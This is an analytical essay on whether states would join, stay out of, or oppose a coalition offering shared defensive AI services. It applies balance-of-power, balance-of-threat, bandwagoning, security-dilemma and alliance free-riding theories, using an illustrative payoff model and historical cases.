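# Would states join or oppose a coalition that offers shared AI defence?

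## The offer of shared AI defence and the theories of how states respond

A defensive AI service is an AI system that protects its users. It might search software for flaws and repair them before an attacker finds them, screen orders for synthetic DNA in case someone is assembling an engineered pathogen, or watch computer networks for rogue AI agents, which are programs that act on their own and outside anyone's control. The states best placed to build such services are those with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A group of these states, the coalition, could keep the services to itself or offer them to any government that accepts its terms.

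How other governments would respond depends on how states choose their allies, and scholars of international relations disagree about that. Kenneth Waltz held that states ally against the strongest side, while Stephen Walt thought they ally against the most dangerous one. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, replied that both had overlooked how many states join the strong because they hope to gain by it. A leading power that expands its influence will unite others against it if strength repels them, but will gain followers with each success if strength attracts them. A coalition with a commanding lead in AI would want to know which to expect before deciding how much to give away and on what conditions.

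### What the coalition offers

The coalition runs the services. In practice, companies under its members' laws train the models, and most of the computers are in member countries. A state that joins later need not run anything. At the least it gets results, such as a repaired program or a warning that an agent has got into a power company's network. It might instead get remote access to a system, so that its own engineers can use a flaw-finding tool on the country's tax system or railways while the provider keeps the model and can cut off access. Or it might get a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to run on its own machines. If the state later quarrels with the provider, its repairs and its copy of the weights will keep working, but it will probably lose remote access. Because the copy works without the provider, the provider cannot take it back from a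 member that starts using it for attack.

In return for the defence, a member mainly gives up autonomy. Plausible terms include safety rules for training powerful models, inspection of large data centres, prompt reports of accidents and a promise not to pass the service on to others. The service itself also limits autonomy, because a member has to let a foreign-built system monitor the traffic on its networks to detect rogue agents.

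Membership is open if any state that accepts the published terms can join, including the coalition's rivals. This standard is demanding because the terms can formally allow rivals to join yet include a condition no rival government could accept, such as foreign inspectors in its military data centres. It also matters who writes the rules after the first members have signed, and who can expel a member or switch off its service. How much a state loses by staying out depends on the service. A repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, including non-members, while monitoring of a country's own networks is available only to members.

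The idea that strong AI can be shared piece by piece owes much to Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Earlier writing had often pictured advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described it as a growing collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Each service performs a bounded task, and developing new services is one of those tasks. A translation service, the standard example, might know more history and chemistry than any person and still only translate text. In a 2018 talk of the same title, Drexler said that agents were useful products of this technology but not central to it. If this picture is right, a state can share a flaw finder without sharing everything else. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the report neglected foundation models,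 large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Drexler's own retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, grants that language models diverged from anything the report had anticipated, but maintains that the abstract picture fits quite well. The objection matters for sharing when a single general model runs every service. The provider can still offer the flaw finder alone and keep the model's other abilities to itself, but only by restricting what users may ask of the model.

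### Ways to respond

A government facing the offer has more choices than yes and no, and scholars have names for most of them.

*Balancing* means acting against a strong or threatening power. A state balances externally by allying with others and internally by building up its own strength. Sweden and Finland balanced against Russia by giving up neutrality and joining NATO, the American-led military alliance. A *counter-alliance* is an alliance that forms in response to another alliance or its leader.

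*Bandwagoning* means aligning with the strong or threatening power, for safety or for gain. Italy did so in June 1940, when it declared war on France after Germany had nearly defeated the French.

*Buck-passing* means leaving others to resist a danger that threatens you too. In 1939 Stalin made a pact with Hitler and left France and Britain to deal with Germany, although Schweller asks whether anyone can distinguish this from bandwagoning to divert an attack elsewhere. A buck-passer in AI would let the coalition hunt rogue agents around the world without helping. This is also free-riding, the broader term for benefiting from protection without contributing to it. Schweller uses *distancing* for a related strategy, in which a weak state keeps away from its more directly threatened neighbours and hopes to be attacked last.

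*Hedging* means keeping ties with both sides, or an independent capability, to avoid depending on one side. India, for example, buys Russian weapons and holds regular security talks with the United States, Japan and Australia. Glenn Snyder's review essay *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991) records that Walt later treated balancing and bandwagoning as ideal types and recommended something similar to hedging, in which states align with one side while staying cordial with the other. A hedger might take the coalition's repairs while paying for a national model that could do the same work less well.

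*Soft balancing* means obstructing a strong state with diplomacy, law or trade without competing militarily. In early 2003 France, Germany and Russia worked together at the United Nations to deny the United States a resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq. A government could soft-balance against the coalition by promoting rival technical standards or voting against its safety rules in international bodies.

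States that join an alliance still fear abandonment, which is being left without help when they need it, and entrapment, which is being drawn into a partner's conflicts. A coalition member might fear that the AI defence service will stop during a crisis, or that the coalition will demand it cut off trade with the coalition's rival before renewing the service.

### Power, threat and profit

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) begins from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from one another. Under anarchy, states put survival first and treat power only as a means to it. If a lesser state helps the strongest side win, nobody can restrain that side afterwards. Waltz therefore expected lesser states, when free to choose, to join the weaker side, which threatens them less and values them more. Under this balance-of-power theory, the coalition's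 prospects are bleak, because other states should balance against those with the strongest AI. The defensive purpose of the services and the open membership do little to change this, since each new member adds to the lead that should worry the states outside.

Waltz's prediction that states will join the weaker side applies only to states that are "free to choose". He also thought that the weak often give way to the strong because resisting them would be foolish. A state with no frontier model, no chip industry and no other supplier is hardly free to choose, so even if many small states joined the coalition, that would be little evidence against his prediction. A better test is how states respond if they could build an alternative or make someone else's alternative work.

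Another, less satisfactory defence of Waltz is that one state's decision to join is not evidence for or against his theory, because the theory concerns properties of the international system, such as the recurrence of war and of balances of power. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, point to a tension between this kind of theory and the work of scholars who apply it in practical research. John Mearsheimer, in *Reckless States and Realism*, finds the defence unpersuasive because the great powers' actions largely determine the outcomes, and a theory that cannot predict the actions can hardly be reliable about the results. His objection is especially strong here because a coalition deciding whom to approach has to deal with individual governments, and a prediction that a balance will eventually form somehow gives it very little guidance.

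Walt started from a puzzle in Waltz's account. During the Cold War the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union, and if states balanced against power alone they should have ganged up on the Americans. Instead, as Walt recalled in Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), Washington had rich and capable allies such as Germany, Japan and Britain, while Moscow's were mostly weak. The answer in Walt's 1985 article "Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power" and 1987 book *The Origins of Alliances* was that states balance against threat, which has four sources:

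- total power, meaning a state's resources taken together
- proximity, since a neighbour can do more harm than a distant state
- offensive capability, meaning forces or other assets suited to conquest
- perceived intentions, meaning how aggressive other governments believe the state to be

The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States, but it was close to the states of Europe and Asia, it had an army built for attack, and its ideology looked aggressive. So those states allied with the stronger and more distant power. Walt's balance-of-threat theory explains this by how threatening each power seemed, not by strength alone, and it suggests how the coalition could seem less threatening. The coalition's total power is very large and will stay so. Proximity is harder to apply, because Walt was thinking of armies and software crosses any distance. Perhaps a state now counts as close to the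 coalition if its banks and ministries run on a member's computers. Offensive capability depends on what else the models behind the services can do. An open offer could help most with how states judge the coalition's intentions, since a government that expects fair terms has less reason to fear the states that set them.

Walt argued that balancing predominates, but he allowed exceptions. Bandwagoning becomes more likely when a state is weak, when it has no credible allies to turn to, or when a war is already all but decided. Most states are weak in AI, and few have credible allies elsewhere. If a lead in AI comes to look permanent, the outcome may seem decided as well. A wave of states joining the coalition would then be compatible with Walt's theory, as an exception to the general pattern. But the theory gives little reason to expect useful services alone to win loyalty, because Walt found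 in his study of the Middle East that aid alone did little to shift alliances.

Schweller thinks this approach is biased because Walt defined bandwagoning as siding with the source of danger and then looked at states under threat, which left out states that ally for gain. Schweller uses the word in its ordinary sense of joining the winning side to get a share of the gains. In his view, states accept the sacrifices of balancing to keep what they have, but they bandwagon to get what they want, usually with little sacrifice and whether or not anyone threatens them.

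What a state wants therefore matters more than who is strongest. Schweller puts this in a small formula. Let x be the cost a state would pay to gain new things it values and y the cost it would pay to defend what it already has; its interest is x − y. Where the result is negative the state is a status-quo state, broadly satisfied with the existing order, and where it is positive the state is revisionist and wants the order changed. Along this line stand four animals. Lions are satisfied great powers that will pay heavily to protect their position. Lambs will pay little for anything, and they tend to appease, follow or hide. Jackals are revisionists with limited aims that trail behind a stronger predator, and wolves are revisionists without limits. (The subtraction hides something, since a state that would pay dearly both to gain and to defend gets the same score as one that would pay for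 neither.)

Two of the older cases apply readily to AI. The Allies limited the founding conference of the United Nations to countries that had entered the war against the Axis by 1 March 1945. Turkey, which had wanted to stay neutral, declared war on 23 February. A founding deadline for the coalition might work in the same way, but it would fill the coalition with states no more committed than Turkey was. The other case is what Schweller calls the wave of the future, in which states join a side because they think the world is heading that way. Schweller judges that the Soviet success with Sputnik, the first satellite, won over more governments than Soviet military pressure ever could. A striking demonstration by a frontier model could attract states in a similar way.

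On this theory, satisfied states will join a coalition that defends the existing order, even when that coalition is the stronger side, while dissatisfied states will look for a rising power that promises them a better place. The theory seems right about many historical choices, but an analyst who infers what a government wants from the side it joins will never find a counterexample. The analyst has to classify states as satisfied or dissatisfied first, using other evidence such as territorial claims or long-standing complaints about who runs international institutions.

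### The security dilemma and the flaw finder

Walt's third source of threat, offensive capability, is a problem even when a state has good intentions, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size was bound to threaten any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade.

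Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether observers can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. The world is doubly dangerous when attack has the advantage and the postures look alike, because peaceful states have to arm just as aggressors do. When the postures look alike but defence has the advantage, states can often find arrangements that leave everyone tolerably secure, and Jervis thinks this describes most of history. When attack has the advantage but the postures look different, aggression is still possible, but other states have warning of it. The world is safest when defence has the advantage and the postures look different.

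A tool that finds software flaws reads a program, guesses where unusual input might make it misbehave, and builds a test input to check. If the test works, it proves to an engineer that the flaw is real and shows what to repair, but it also gives an attacker most of what they need to break in. Defenders and attackers do the same work up to that point and differ only in how they use the result. A purely defensive weapon, in Jervis's sense, can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. The finished repair fits that definition about as well as a fortress wall does, but the tool that found the flaw does not.

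Diplomats trying to ban offensive weapons between the world wars argued over whether they could be told apart from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some cases are clear even if the line is blurred. Jervis leans towards Simon, and his article offers a criterion that fits software rather well, which is that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. An attacker can use a software flaw only until the owner repairs it, so a coalition that promptly tells every affected owner about the flaws it finds, including owners in rival countries, gives up their offensive value. If it tells only its members, everyone else remains exposed. Outsiders could check part of this by watching which repairs appear and when, but they could not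 see the flaws the coalition had decided to keep secret.

The balance between attack and defence can change, as can whether a tool looks offensive or defensive. Wide use of flaw-finding tools favours defence when owners install repairs within hours. But if hospitals and water companies take months, attackers can use each announced repair to find the flaw in systems that still have it. The world may then move towards the doubly dangerous kind, in which attack has the advantage and states can't tell offensive tools from defensive ones.

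Even perfect defence would not reassure everyone, because it can also protect an aggressor. Jervis remarks that criminals can wear bulletproof vests as well as policemen can. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once forts closed the western border to France, the countries of Central Europe would start to think differently about their foreign policies. A coalition whose own networks nobody could break into would have less to fear from retaliation, and others might reasonably wonder what it would do with that freedom. Drexler's 2019 report calls the offensive potential of nominally defensive systems a leading strategic problem. It imagines "impartial, genuinely defensive security services" that designers would prepare through contests between simulated attackers and defenders. The simulations could make generous assumptions about attackers' abilities while giving the defenders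 a vast advantage in quantity. The services would include continuing physical surveillance, and crude versions might need stringent limits on what physical resources anyone could hold. The report doesn't explain how powerful and cautious governments would come to accept this. It warns that a different plan, in which a single AI agent takes control of the world, could hardly avoid provoking pre-emptive opposition. A coalition that seemed about to become invulnerable might provoke the same response.

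The coalition's membership may ease or worsen these fears. Jervis argues that most major campaigns of expansion were each waged by one dominant nation, while coalitions of rough equals usually defend the status quo, because partners in conquest soon quarrel over the gains. Several states running services side by side should therefore look less alarming than one state that owns every model and supplies the others as customers. Jervis's argument also suggests that peaceful states will join or tolerate services they can see are defensive, and may resist ones they cannot judge, though he did not offer it as a theory of who allies with whom. The easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has either to enter a larger and safer unit or to be especially suspicious of others.

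### Whom is a joiner balancing against?

A mid-sized state could sign the coalition's treaty for different reasons. Its government may be worried about rogue AI agents and want the best available protection, in which case it is balancing against a danger that is not a state. It may be worried about a powerful neighbour and want the coalition on its side, in which case it is balancing against a rival state. Or it may have decided that the coalition will win and that it can gain more by joining than by staying out, which is bandwagoning. An observer could not distinguish these motives from the signature alone, and possibly not from the government's public statements either.

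Scholars have had the same difficulty with cases they know far better. In 1991, more than thirty countries, with a combined economic output perhaps a hundred times Iraq's, drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Walt and Schweller agree on the facts but classify the coalition differently. Walt, in the Fletcher Security Review interview, counts it as support for balance-of-threat theory, since Iraq was the threat and the states combined against it. Schweller counts it as bandwagoning, since states were joining the side that was sure to win.

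Balancing usually refers to how states respond to other states, but there is a precedent for applying the term to other kinds of threat. Steven David, who studied alliances in poorer countries, argued that leaders there balance against domestic enemies as well as foreign ones, and will appease a hostile great power if that helps them deal with a more urgent danger at home. He called this omnibalancing. Schweller judged it consistent with Walt's general claim that states balance against the most dangerous threat to their survival. If rebels can be that threat, a rogue AI agent in the power grid presumably can be too. A state could therefore dislike or even fear the coalition and still join because it feared rogue agents more.

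The best evidence of why a member joined would be its reaction when the rival state asked to join. A government that joined out of fear of rogue AI should welcome the request, since an agent that escapes in the rival's data centres can also cross the border. One that joined for protection against the rival should object, or at least try to deny the rival the more sensitive services. A bandwagoner would probably ask whether its own share of the benefits would shrink. A similar test is whether the member would accept an equally good service from the other side. A state worried only about rogue agents has much less reason to refuse it.

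The concessions a member makes also help show why it joined. Walt associated bandwagoning with unequal exchange, in which the weaker state makes lopsided concessions and accepts illegitimate conduct by its new patron. Inspections of data centres are clearly related to AI safety, but a treaty that also required many unrelated concessions, such as votes at the United Nations, basing rights or silence about a patron's misdeeds, would look like submission or a bargain for favours. The timing of signatures is further evidence of motive. A rush to sign after a serious AI accident would suggest fear of rogue AI, one after a rival's troops had moved would suggest fear of the rival, and one just before a membership deadline would suggest opportunism.

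Members' motives should also become easier to distinguish if the coalition loses its lead. Schweller likens bandwagoning to a ball rolling downhill, with each success producing the next, and setbacks would build on each other in the same way. Members that joined to be on the winning side would gradually leave, and those pressed into joining would leave sooner, since unwilling followers tend to leave at the first chance. Members that joined for help against a rival would have more reason to stay. None of these signs is conclusive on its own, and most governments will have joined for several reasons. The private papers that would show which reason mattered most usually stay closed for decades.

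For the same reason, counting members would tell us very little about which theory is right. The theories differ more clearly in their predictions about which states will join and which will resist, provided that someone has established beforehand what each government wants and whom it fears.

| Theory | Who should join | Who should oppose | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz's balance of power | States too weak to affect the balance, and states that regard some other side as the strongest | Other major powers, and any lesser state that is free to choose | Capable states with a workable alternative keep joining the strongest side, and neither a counter-alliance nor national build-ups follow |
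| Walt's balance of threat | States that fear a rival, or rogue AI, more than they fear the coalition; weak states with no other ally | States that see the coalition as their greatest danger and have allies to turn to | Capable states with other allies join a coalition they regard as their greatest danger, or states that think it harmless organise against it |
| Schweller's bandwagoning for profit | Satisfied states, if the coalition defends the existing order; dissatisfied states with limited aims, if it offers them gains | Revisionist states with unlimited aims, and lesser ones with a better offer elsewhere | States that analysts classed as satisfied beforehand oppose a coalition that defends the existing order, or rewards make no difference to who joins |
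| Jervis's security dilemma | Status-quo states that can see the services are of little use for attack | States that cannot tell, including peaceful ones | Peaceful states arm just as fast against services that plainly cannot attack as against services that can |

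## A worked example of one state's choice to join, stay out or oppose

A small calculation can show which considerations decide a state's choice, and how much each of them has to change before the state chooses differently. Take a mid-sized state with no frontier model of its own. It can join the coalition, stay out, or work to break the coalition's lead, and these options are worth:

- joining: rB − (1 − r)L − A − R
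- staying out: sB
- opposing: qG − C

B is the value of full protection, and r is the chance that the service still runs when the state needs it. L is the loss if the provider has cut the service off, after counting any free protection the state still gets. A is the burden of the coalition's conditions, and R is the harm from retaliation by the coalition's rival. A state that stays out gets a share s of the protection free. A state that opposes the coalition succeeds with chance q, gains G if it does, and loses C either way. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter.

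Let B = 100, r = 0.9, L = 50, A = 20, R = 10 and s = 0.4. Joining is worth 90 − 5 − 20 − 10 = 55 and staying out is worth 40, so the state joins. If r drops to 0.7, joining is worth 25 and the state stays out. The two options are equal at r = 0.8, so a state that would join a service it thinks 90% reliable would turn down one it thinks 75% reliable. If r stays at 0.9 but s rises to 0.6, staying out is worth 60, so the state free-rides even though the offer to members is as good as before. With q = 0.1, G = 200 and C = 25, opposing is worth −5, which makes it a poor choice for a state this size.

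The coalition's rival might lose 80 from the conditions, since they could include foreign inspectors in its military data centres, and R is 0 because the rival won't retaliate against itself. With q = 0.4, G = 200 and C = 25, opposing is worth 55, staying out 40 and joining 5. Even 5 is a high estimate, because it assumes that the rival trusts the service as much as a friendly state does. If r were 0.5, joining would be worth −55.

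| Case | Joining | Staying out | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized state, starting values | 55 | 40 | −5 |
| Less reliable service (r = 0.7) | 25 | 40 | −5 |
| More free protection (s = 0.6) | 55 | 60 | −5 |
| The rival | 5 | 40 | 55 |

### Free protection

Economists have studied free-riding in military alliances since the 1960s. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why the larger members of NATO seemed to pay more than their share. They treated an alliance as a producer of collective goods. A good is collective if nobody can feasibly stop non-payers from enjoying it, or if supplying one more user costs little or nothing, and many goods meet both conditions.

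In the example, two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, face the same defence costs. Each buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country. Alone, Big Atlantis buys more because it values defence more highly. When the two become allies, each also benefits from what the other has bought. The last units are now worth less to each country than they cost, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total has fallen to what it would have bought alone. That is still more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. The result is less extreme once the model accounts for free defence making Little Atlantis richer, but Big Atlantis still pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits.

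The allies also buy too little in total, since each counts only its own benefit. If three states each value repairing a program at 40 and the repair costs 100, none will pay for it alone, even though it is worth 120 to them together.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the argument on fourteen NATO countries in 1964. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of them on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9% of its national product and Luxembourg 1.7%. This is modest support, since it comes from a single year and American forces also had work outside Europe. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and spent 7.7%, more than any other member except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which Olson and Zeckhauser cite as a purely national use of forces that also strengthen an alliance. National uses like this reduce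 free-riding, so a state that runs a flaw finder to protect its own tax system will probably keep paying for it whatever its allies do.

AI services differ in how far they are collective goods. A published repair to widely used software is fully collective, since non-members can install it too and another copy costs nothing. The coalition could give its members the repair a few weeks early, but it could hardly withhold it from other states for good, because banks and airlines inside and outside the coalition run the same programs. Monitoring a country's networks is not a collective good, because the provider needs the government's permission and equipment on the spot, and every additional network takes more computing and more staff. Remote access to a model is similar, since the provider can close an account and each request uses computing power. The provider can also refuse to give a state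 a copy of the model's weights, but it cannot cut off the state's use of them after handing them over.

Other services fall in between. When members screen orders for synthetic DNA, an epidemic becomes less likely everywhere, although a determined buyer can order from a company in a country that doesn't screen. An outsider also benefits when a member shuts down a rogue agent that would have spread abroad. The value of s is therefore high for a coalition that mostly repairs shared software and low for one that mostly monitors networks.

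Olson and Zeckhauser point out that an alliance may find it almost impossible to deny protection to a state that lies behind one of its members. If such a state finds membership a burden, it has a reason to stay out of the formal organisation. A country that runs the same software as the coalition's members is in much the same position. The coalition could lower s by withholding repairs, but this would harm the coalition too, because attackers and rogue agents could work from unrepaired machines abroad. Keeping flaws secret would also make the coalition look more dangerous, for the reasons Jervis gives about weapons that depend on surprise.

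### Abandonment and entrapment

A provider that can switch off a service to exclude free riders can also switch it off for members. The services that attract members best, because outsiders can't have them, are therefore also the ones members have most reason to fear losing. Allies of the United States experienced this risk in 2026, when interruptions affected their access to American models.

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes allies as torn between the fear of abandonment and the fear of entrapment, concepts he credits to Michael Mandelbaum. In the model, abandonment is the term (1 − r)L. Entrapment falls under both A and R, since a member may have to cut its trade with the rival and then suffer the rival's response. Reducing one fear can easily increase the other. Suppose the mid-sized state hosts the coalition's data centres, which makes it too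 important for the coalition to drop, and r rises to 1. The state gains 15. But if the rival now regards the state as an enemy base and R rises from 10 to 30, the state loses 20, and joining is worth 50 instead of 55.

The value of r will differ between members. Snyder argues that the stronger ally has less direct dependence on its partner but more indirect dependence. The European members of NATO needed American help to defend themselves. The United States didn't need their help for its own defence, but it had a strategic interest in keeping Soviet power out of Europe. A coalition would have a similar interest in protecting a member whose networks the rival might otherwise take over, and less interest in protecting a remote member that nobody is trying to win over.

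Members also differ in their power to get firmer promises. Before 1914, France strengthened its alliance with Russia by increasing its own commitment, but it strengthened its ties with Britain by getting the British to commit more firmly. Snyder's explanation is that France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, but had the advantage with Britain. A state with chip factories that the coalition relies on could probably insist on a guaranteed service. A state with nothing comparable would have to offer more and accept a vaguer promise. Snyder thinks a weak and ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, so the provider has a reason to keep the promise vague.

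A state can also reduce L in advance. *International Power* (2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models why countries use industrial and trade policy to depend less on possible adversaries. The incentive is stronger when the trade is lopsided and the goods are hard to replace, and both conditions broadly apply to frontier models for most countries. Suppose a national backup system would lower L from 50 to 20. On average, this would be worth only 3 at r = 0.9 and 9 at r = 0.7. A government that trusts its provider will therefore spend little on a backup, and less than one that doesn't. But at r = 0.7 even a free backup would raise the value of joining only to 34, which is still less than the 40 from staying out.

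Doubts about a partner may change the kind of membership a state wants. In a survey of South Korean citizens, Leppo found that unreliable partners reduced trust in the alliance agreement and made people want less military integration. A state that doubted the coalition might similarly accept its software repairs but refuse to let it monitor government networks.

### The rival and the third state

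For the rival, most of G is harm that it expects to avoid by breaking the coalition's lead, so Walt's sources of threat enter the calculation through G. Easing the conditions has surprisingly little effect on the rival's choice. If the coalition lowers A from 80 to 50, joining is worth 35 and the rival still opposes. It would join only if A fell below 30. A smaller change is enough to make the rival stay out. If G falls from 200 to 160, opposing is worth 39, just under the 40 from staying out.

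The coalition would find it hard to convince the rival that it has less to fear. Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), argue that all balancing comes from commitment problems. Balancing burdens both sides, so they would prefer a bargain, but a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself never to use its new strength. China's neighbours in Southeast Asia, for example, would have little reason to balance against it if it could irrevocably give up its claims in the South China Sea. The rival would likewise doubt a coalition's promise never to use its models for attack, since a later government could break it. Savic and Shirkey also conclude that uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities causes potential balancers more trouble than uncertainty about its intentions. If they are right, the coalition might lower G more by letting outsiders test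 what its systems can do than by issuing declarations, although tests might also alarm them.

More free protection could leave the coalition with fewer members and fewer opponents. At s = 0.6, the rival gets 60 from staying out and 55 from opposing, so it stops opposing, while the mid-sized state stops joining. But this assumes that a state loses its free protection when it opposes the coalition, which is unrealistic for published repairs. If the rival keeps its share while opposing, opposing is worth 95 at the original s of 0.4, and giving away more repairs makes staying out and opposing more valuable by the same amount.

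Most governments are in neither position. They are third states watching a contest between others. Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) used a formal model with three states to ask when the third would balance, bandwagon or wait. *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics* (Özgüler 2013) reports that Powell found no general tendency to balance. This may be because the third state has competing incentives. If it joins the weaker side and tips the balance, it can demand a large share of the gains, an argument Snyder uses in support of Waltz. But joining the stronger side gives it better odds of winning, and waiting lets it avoid losses from fighting.

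Powell's later paper, *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition*, adds a third actor to a standard model in which two sides fight until one gives up. This actor cares who wins and, if it takes a side, also wants to be on the winning one. While the fighting lasts, it either profits or loses from it. Powell identifies strong pressures that make the actor's choice hard to predict and coalitions unstable. The contest over AI isn't a war, but a country that sells chips or data-centre space to both sides would similarly profit from a long contest, and would have a reason not to settle it by joining.

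Özgüler's own model is more favourable to Waltz. Each state divides a fixed stock of resources among all the others, treating each as a possible opponent. If there is no hegemon and every state vigorously pursues its own security, any two states end up devoting equal resources against each other, and all are equally insecure. This supports the idea that a desire for security alone can produce a kind of balance. The model is less helpful for predicting who joins a coalition, because its states regard all others as equally threatening. The result also assumes there is no hegemon, and a coalition with a commanding lead in AI might well count as one.

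### How early joiners change later choices

The calculations so far treat each state as if it decided alone. But R probably falls as members join, because a rival that can easily punish one country would lose a lot by breaking off trade with ten. Suppose five states are considering the offer. R is 30 for the first to join and falls by 5 with each member already in. The five states would lose 10, 18, 23, 28 and 33 by accepting the conditions, and every other variable keeps its starting value.

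For the first state, joining is worth 85 − 10 − 30 = 45 and staying out is worth 40, so it joins. R then falls to 25, which makes joining worth 42 to the second state. The other three states then join in turn, each with a payoff of 42.

Now suppose the first state loses 16 from the conditions instead of 10. Joining is then worth 39 to it, so it stays out. The others would face the same retaliation and lose more from the conditions, so they stay out too. The coalition gets no members, whereas it would get all five if the first state lost only 10. Yet all five would still gain if they joined together, since R would then be 10 for each and even the least willing state would get 42. A treaty that takes effect only when all five have ratified it could get them to join, because no state would have to face the rival alone. The coalition could also ease the first state's conditions enough to reduce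 its loss by a little more than 1.

Protection that reaches non-members can stop a coalition from growing. In the case where the conditions reduce the first state's value from joining by 10, suppose that each member adds 0.03 to s, perhaps because more members find and report more flaws. After the first state joins, staying out is worth 43 to every other state. The second state would get only 42 from joining, so the coalition stops at one member.

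### What the model leaves out

Its largest omission is time. A state can wait and decide next year, when it will know more about whether the coalition keeps its word. Savic and Shirkey, citing Powell, argue that a state balances only if it thinks acting now will be easier or more effective than acting later. They expect states to delay balancing more often than they leave it to others. With AI, delay could hurt a state if the coalition's lead is growing, because q may fall while the state waits to learn more about the coalition.

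The model also fixes the terms in advance, while real governments bargain over them. Olson and Zeckhauser note that an ally can meet part of its share with policy concessions instead of forces, but allies who give up control over policy value the alliance less. A and B are therefore connected, because a coalition that demands more may also make its protection worth less to its members. Bargaining often favours small members, because a large country loses more by withholding its contribution and has less to gain from a small ally's. A treaty that obliges the large country to defend everyone also takes away its best threat, which is to refuse to defend its allies. A provider of remote AI services can still threaten to withhold them unless the treaty says otherwise, so small members would be in a weaker position than NATO's were.

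Averages can also mislead. At r = 0.9, a loss of 50 counts for only 5 in the average, but a government might refuse a one-in-ten chance of losing its power grid during a war, whatever the average. B also measures only a state's own protection. In Waltz's theory, a state must also consider how much its membership strengthens the side that is already strongest. A government that reasoned this way would value joining less, even if the service never failed.

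The example also leaves out domestic politics, as does Snyder's article, which treats states as single rational actors for simplicity. The ministry that wants protection for hospitals may not be the one that has to admit foreign inspectors, and a national AI company might lobby against a service that would replace its own.

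## How often states have balanced against the strongest power

Scholars have looked for balancing in the modern Middle East, in five centuries of European diplomacy and among ancient empires. They disagree about how common it is, partly because some count alliances, some count states, and some ask only whether anyone stopped the strongest power.

### The Middle East, 1955 to 1979

Walt took most of his evidence from the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, when Arab governments competed with one another, fought Israel and accepted help from Washington or Moscow. For each alliance in the region, he examined what each member was responding to. Because he counted informal security cooperation as well as treaties, he had to judge from diplomatic history when an alliance existed and why a government had entered it. He concluded that states balanced far more often than they bandwagoned, and that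 they balanced against threats more than against power.

This supports Walt's theory more than Waltz's, because a government that allied with the stronger superpower against a neighbour still counted as balancing.

The result also depends on which states the study includes. Suppose ten states face a strong neighbour. Two ally against it, one joins it and seven do nothing. The rate of balancing is 67% in a study that counts only the three states that took sides, but 20% in a study that counts all ten. Walt's survey is closer to the first kind of study, so it mostly shows which side states choose when they take one. Many governments offered AI defence may never take a side.

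How common bandwagoning seems depends as much on how it is defined. Under Schweller's broader definition, it appears far more widespread than Walt suggests. Steven David, whose idea of omnibalancing includes enemies at home, denied that Egypt's move from the Soviet to the American side in the 1970s was bandwagoning, because Egypt had not appeased its main threat.

Deborah Larson, another critic, argued that weak regimes often bandwagon to stay in office. A powerful patron can stop subversion from abroad, undermine the regime's domestic rivals and provide economic help. Schweller thinks Walt has a good answer, since such regimes are weak states and Walt's theory already expects weak states to bandwagon. But this answer makes the theory harder to test, because a weak state that bandwagons can never count against it. Larson's argument also suggests that a shaky government might join an AI coalition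 because foreign-built network monitoring could help it find its opponents as well as rogue agents.

### Great powers and small states in Europe

In 2005, Jack Levy and William Thompson studied only great powers, in Europe from 1495 to 1999, and asked when the others allied against the strongest. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarises the result. Great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers with a smaller advantage. The threshold for balancing was around a third of the military resources in the system.

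Small states appear to have behaved differently. In a 1994 review of about 300 years of international politics, the historian Paul Schroeder denied that balancing, however defined, was the most common response. Many states bandwagoned. Others hid, for example by declaring themselves neutral and hoping that the danger would pass. Some tried to remove the source of the conflict through shared rules or institutions, which Schroeder called transcending. A coalition that publishes its terms and admits its rivals is in effect asking governments to transcend. A state that joined for this reason would fit neither side of the debate between Waltz and Schweller.

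Schroeder advised historians not to adopt neo-realism, the school that Waltz founded. In their exchange with him, *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995), his critics Colin and Miriam Fendius Elman called his article an important addition to the debate, but argued that evidence against balancing might fit another kind of realism, in which a dominant state keeps the peace. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), objects that this makes realism impossible to refute, because one version predicts balancing and another predicts lasting dominance.

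Whether the wars against Napoleon count as a case of balancing depends on how balancing is measured. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argue that Napoleon threatened the international system at least as much as the Soviet Union did later, yet states balanced against the Soviet Union and not against him. Fiammenghi accepts that many states joined France, out of fear or in the hope of territory, and that Austria in 1809 and Russia in 1812 fought France almost alone. But he thinks balancing prevailed, because Austria, Britain and Russia were strong enough to endanger France without states such as Denmark or Saxony. He compares counting states to judging a company by the number of goods it sells instead of by its profits.

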